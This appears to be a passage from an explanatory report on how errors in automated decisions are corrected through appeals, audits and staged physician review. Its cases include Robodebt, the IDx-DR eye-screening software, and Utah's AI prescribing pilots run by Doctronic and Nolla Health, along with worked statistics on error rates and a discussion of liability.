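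People also have to act on an explanation themselves. Colorado's law lets them correct wrong data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". In a case like Robodebt, where the data were accurate but the rule was faulty, they would have to ask for human review.

### How many errors do appeals correct?

An appeal brings in a new decision-maker who may be able to obtain evidence that the person can't. But it corrects only the errors that people appeal. If a share *s* of people with wrong decisions appeal, and a share *w* of those appeals succeed, the share of errors corrected is *s* × *w*. If a tenth of people with wrong decisions appeal, even a tribunal that decides every appeal correctly corrects only a tenth of the errors.

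Good figures on appeals against AI decisions are scarce, but US health insurance gives a rough idea of how often appeals reverse denials. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers, private companies that cover mostly older people, denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore fully or partly reversed about 9.6% of all denials. If 30% of denials had been wrong, and every reversal was justified, appeals would have corrected about a third of the errors.

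Those denials came from both software and staff, and patients often have a doctor to help them appeal. People who face a decision alone probably appeal less. KFF found that customers with Affordable Care Act marketplace plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023.

A high success rate on appeal may mean that the original decisions were poor, or that only people with strong cases appealed. When few people appeal, an organisation also has a financial incentive to tolerate wrongful refusals, since each one saves it money unless the person objects. People without independent evidence are among the least likely to object, because they may not suspect that the decision is wrong. Those who do object may have to wait months, with the debt already due or the job already filled.

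Tribunal decisions against Robodebt cancelled individual debts, but Community Legal Centres Australia notes that the scheme continued despite many such rulings. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal by the department could have led to a public ruling, but the department did not appeal, and it kept using the method on everyone else. One successful appeal against a faulty rule could help hundreds of thousands of people, but only if the agency has to apply the result to all of them.

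### Audits that do not wait for a complaint

An auditor can look for errors among people who never complained, and can find a fault as common as Robodebt's quickly. If one debt in ten had been wrong, comparing 29 randomly chosen debts with employers' pay records would have given an auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). Recipients would not have needed to keep payslips, understand averaging or hire a lawyer.

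Audits are less likely to catch rare errors, such as a mistake in one person's file. If a tax record lists a job someone never had, that person will probably notice before an auditor does. Audits are therefore best for finding faulty rules and models, while appeals are better for dealing with unusual facts about one case. Explanations can help with both, because a person can see from one that they have grounds for appeal, and a journalist or charity can notice that many people have received the same odd reason.

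Colorado has moved away from this kind of check. As ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains, the new law drops the duty of care and annual impact assessments, but companies still have to keep records and face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies had complained about the cost of the old law, and impact assessments that companies write about themselves may not reveal much. But without the assessments, the law relies more on people noticing that something is wrong and asking for a review.

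An audit also fails if the auditor depends on the agency for information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the Australian government, examined Robodebt in 2017 and did not stop it. The Royal Commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman about the scheme's legality. The Commission recommended that the government create or empower a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

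## When can AI act without a professional reviewing each case?

Robodebt replaced officials' checks of individual cases with a faulty formula. Some medical software also acts without a professional checking each case, but regulators either asked for a trial first or had doctors review everything at first. The clearest US examples are software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease and two pilot programs in Utah in which AI issues prescriptions.

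### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Systematic screening for this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy, prevents 95% of vision loss, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. But eye specialists are scarce, some doctors don't refer their patients for screening, and some patients don't go.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any medical specialty to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It is now called LumineticsCore, as *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software checks for retinopathy that is more than mild. If the software detects it, the patient should see an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient should return for screening in a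 year. The software does not choose a treatment or check for other eye diseases, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

The FDA based its decision on a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, none of whom had a history of retinopathy. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes how specialist graders in Wisconsin judged the same patients from wider photographs and a scan of the retina's layers. The graders therefore had independent evidence that the software lacked. The researchers had also set the pass marks in advance, so nobody could choose a flattering standard after seeing the results:

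| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom the software flagged) | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity (share of patients without it whom the software cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The software could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of patients. Only 198 patients had the disease, so the plausible range for sensitivity was wide (81.8% to 91.2%), and the true figure could be slightly below the pass mark.

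About 24% of the patients had more than mild retinopathy. Among 1,000 similar patients, IDx-DR would flag about 208 of the 238 with the disease and about 71 of the 762 without it. A specialist would then examine these 279 people and clear the 71. Nobody would examine the 30 patients the software missed. They would make up about 4% of those told to come back in a year.

Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next screening is another chance to detect it in those 30 people. If the software's errors in the two years were unrelated, it would miss the disease both times in fewer than 2% of people who have it (0.128² ≈ 0.016). The real figure is probably higher, since damage that is hard to see in one year's photograph may also be hard to see in the next.

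A correct positive result also helps only if the patient goes to the specialist. Suppose that, without IDx-DR, half of the 238 people with the disease would have seen a specialist, who would have found all 119 cases. IDx-DR would match that number only if at least 57% of the 208 people it correctly flagged followed up their referral.

### Results from routine use in Europe

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used IDx-DR. A later study, *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, compared its results with an ophthalmologist's eye examination. For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 94.4% and specificity 90.5%. Both figures fell when the researchers included patients whose photographs were missing or unreadable. These patients go unscreened unless the clinic remembers to send them to a specialist.

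*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, reports that IDx-DR's sensitivity in a Dutch diabetes care programme depended on how disease needing referral was defined. It was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another. For sight-threatening retinopathy, it was about 62% to 64%. But even under the second standard, 97% of the patients whom the software cleared had no disease needing referral, mainly because few patients in the programme had any.

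The same review describes NaIA-RD, a Spanish tool evaluated in a study of more than 42,000 patients before and after its introduction. Family doctors there already read the retinal photographs, and the tool helped them find more disease while keeping false alarms low. When it was used autonomously, it cut clinicians' workload by more than three-quarters without missing any case of sight-threatening disease.

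That result is better evidence of lower workload than of perfect safety. A study with 42,000 patients may include far fewer whose sight is at risk, and the software's miss rate for such cases can be measured only in those patients. If there were 300 of them and the software missed none, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. If there were 30, it could be nearly 10%.

### Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions

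Utah created its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and an industry's regulator can together suspend particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, in return for safeguards and regular reports. The office can extend the arrangement twice.

Doctronic, an AI health company, launched a pilot under this scheme in January 2026. Its AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. According to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system compares this with a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in the patient's health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

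Under the original agreement, physicians would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy, and from then on they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI, and they or the patient can ask for a physician.

The first results covered five months of full review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommendations, so the second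 approved about two-thirds of the cases the first had not.

Physicians also judged that 31% of the cases the AI passed to them did not need their attention. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review. The second physicians also looked only at cases in which the first had objected, so they could find needless objections but not renewals that both the AI and the first physician had wrongly approved.

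In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board, who had learned of the pilot only after it began, asked for its immediate suspension. They argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board objected mainly to the later stages.

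The board and the office now have a joint working group, and the office has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. One was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones.

### Utah's pilot for new prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI decides whether a patient should start a treatment. Adults in Utah send photos of their face and answer set questions, and the AI chooses from an approved list of acne creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

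A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 patients after the AI has issued them, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat stricter rules for such pilots. Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. A company can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the AI never misses a "hard stop" such as pregnancy. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full review.

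Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations in earlier real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how varied the cases were. If one standard gel suited 96 of every 100 patients, a program that prescribed it to everyone would have about the same agreement rate, but the other four patients would get the wrong treatment.

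Physicians who review Nolla's prescriptions also rely on the photographs and answers the AI collected. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the AI and the physician will probably make the same mistake. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the graders had better images than the software did.

### What a run of cases without errors can show

Suppose a share *p* of an AI's prescriptions contain a serious error. The chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

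p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3.0% | 1 in 34 |
| 250 (Doctronic's original first stage) | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 600 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.5% | 1 in 201 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's original first two stages) | 0.24% | 1 in 418 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

The first stages can therefore expose a system that often makes serious errors, but they provide little evidence about rare errors. If one Nolla prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would be a 55% chance of finding none among the first 600. At the same rate, 100,000 later prescriptions would contain about 100 serious errors.

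These limits also assume that physicians notice every serious error they review. If they notice only 60%, the highest plausible rate rises from 3% to about 5% after 100 cases, and from 0.5% to about 0.8% after 600. Some harms will appear only after the review. A physician who reads the record the next day can't know that the patient will have a severe skin reaction, or that the "acne" will turn out to be another disease.

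An average over all patients can also hide a group for whom the AI is dangerous. If 2 of Nolla's first 100 applicants were pregnant and the AI correctly stopped both, it could still be missing up to 78% of pregnant applicants. Testers can make up for the small sample by inventing several hundred pregnant applicants, though these may describe themselves more clearly than real ones. Utah plans for independent auditors to stress-test the systems' safeguards.

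Doctronic's first stage had a similar weakness. Its list contains about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one prescription each would have provided little more than one case per drug on average. The office later changed the rule so that each group of drugs needs its own 250 renewals before moving to the second stage. This is a clear improvement, but a 1.2% error rate within a group would still be plausible.

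Sampling in the last stage helps detect when a system gets worse. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 50 prescriptions would have a 92% chance of including at least one error. But a 10% sample will miss nine out of ten isolated errors. A company that reviewed a tenth of its prescriptions would have to issue 300,000 to collect the 30,000 reviewed cases in the last row of the table.

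No practical pilot can include enough cases to rule out rare harms, so patients' safety depends more on limiting what the AI can do. Nolla's AI can choose an unsuitable gel, which may irritate the skin or delay the right treatment, but it can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. A 0.5% error rate might be acceptable for the gels but would be intolerable for isotretinoin.

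### What these systems have in common

The three US systems share five features:

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | Detects one eye disease | Renews existing prescriptions | Treats adults' acne that is not severe |
| Limited actions | Advises a specialist visit or screening in a year | Approves up to 90 days of a listed drug | Chooses a listed cream or gel |
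| Route to a human | A specialist examines people with positive results | The patient, pharmacist or software can call in a physician | The patient can consult a physician free of charge at any time |
| Monitoring | The maker must report serious injuries to the FDA | Staged review and monthly reports to the state | Staged review and monthly reports to the state |
| Responsible party | The maker | The company, with a physician's name on each prescription | The company, with a physician's name on each prescription |

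DERM, the skin cancer software, has a similarly narrow task when it discharges NHS patients without a dermatologist's review. A general chatbot that answers health questions usually has only one of these features, which is that a company owns it. In Google's g-AMIE trial, the chatbot that interviewed patients had a broader task than DERM and similar systems, but a physician had to approve its advice.

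Of the five features, access to a human is the easiest to overestimate. It works well when the software flags a difficult case or the patient suspects a problem. A patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears has no symptoms yet, and so no reason to ask for a specialist. Repeating the test every year protects that patient more than a helpline would.

Acne patients can notice a failure more easily than most lay users because they can see whether a gel works. A patient taking a blood pressure drug feels much the same whether the dose is right or wrong, so Doctronic's users depend far more on its questions and on physicians' later checks.

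A bounded task can also grow. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add drugs, perhaps including injectables for diabetes, once it has shown that the system is safe. Evidence that the system is safe for blood pressure tablets would do little to show that it is safe for insulin, which can quickly cause a coma if the dose is too high.

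### Who is liable?

A patient injured by a doctor's mistake normally has to show that a competent doctor would have acted differently. If no doctor looked at the case, the patient might sue the company for careless design or monitoring, argue that the software was a defective product, or sue the physician whose name is on the prescription. The first claim is difficult because the patient can't inspect the software, the second because US courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and the third because the named physician may never have seen the request.

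IDx-DR's maker accepted liability in its contracts, so clinicians don't carry it. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional. It makes sense for the maker to be liable, because a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't catch the software's errors.

Utah assigns responsibility less clearly. Doctronic's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the state promised not to discipline a physician who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. In its published answers, however, the office tells patients that licensed professionals carry responsibility and that their licensing standards are "untouched". A patient who sees a physician's name on the label could easily believe that the physician had considered their case.

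Doctronic's terms of service also said the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Mello had already called the company's accountability unclear when the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for harm from renewals. The office's later contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids such disclaimers from the start and makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring.

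The state also requires companies in these pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. Outside insurance is much safer for patients, because a small company that insures itself may not have the money to pay a patient who wins a lawsuit.

An AI system that has a state's permission may still need federal permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The system would rank high for autonomy and probably low for the consequences of an error, the two axes in the FDA's discussion paper.

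Vaidya reported that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible. Their case is strongest when no clinician reviews each output, because only the developer sees the results for all patients and can find a pattern of errors and correct it for everyone. A developer that pays for missed errors also has a reason to keep looking for them after a pilot ends, which matters because pilots are too small to reveal rare harms.

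Developers can reasonably reply that they don't control whether a clinic takes blurred photographs or fails to pass on a referral, or whether a patient gives a false answer. Whoever could have prevented those failures should remain responsible for them. Strict liability might also make software refer too many people, much as Chen and colleagues suspected that fear of lawsuits had made a chatbot favour tests over drugs. But at present, patients often bear the loss, even though they are least able to prevent it.

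EU law is moving towards the provider groups' position. The 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have to apply it from 9 December 2026. An injured person normally still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume either point when it is likely to be true.

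### How review of every case can do harm

A rule that a professional must approve every output works only if a professional is available. If an ophthalmologist had to read every IDx-DR photograph, the shortage of ophthalmologists would still limit screening. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't reach a doctor may go weeks without them.

The Utah office's May memo makes this case for prescription renewals. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The memo also cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic's chief executive attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, but he includes cost in that share, and faster renewals do not make a drug cheaper. It is therefore unknown how many lives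 automatic renewals could save, but the number is probably much smaller than these figures suggest.

Ordinary review is also less thorough than the medical board describes. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little attention to recent tests. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill, sometimes for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Requiring a careful reassessment for every AI renewal would hold the AI to a standard that many human renewals do not meet.

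The memo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic's patients also need their drugs for long-term illnesses, where missing records matter most. In a joint letter, the American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. An AI that asks good questions could notice some of these cases, but it can't see swollen ankles that the patient doesn't mention.

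Reviewers can also overrule the AI when it is right, as experts did in several of the experiments on medical advice. Doctronic's results give a rough idea of how often this happens. For every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician held up nine, and a second physician thought about six of those were appropriate. If the second physicians were right, the review needlessly delayed about two patients for each one whose renewal deserved a closer look.

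Whether that is a good exchange depends on the drug. Delaying two renewals of allergy tablets to check a third is probably not worth a physician's time. For apixaban, which prevents blood clots, a wrong renewal could cause serious bleeding, which may justify two short delays. But a delay can also be dangerous, because patients who miss doses have a higher risk of stroke.

The memo proposed a compromise for apixaban and similar drugs. The AI would ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations, and would send the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. Other patients would receive a 30-day supply immediately if recent laboratory results were on file, and would have to see a physician after about 90 days.
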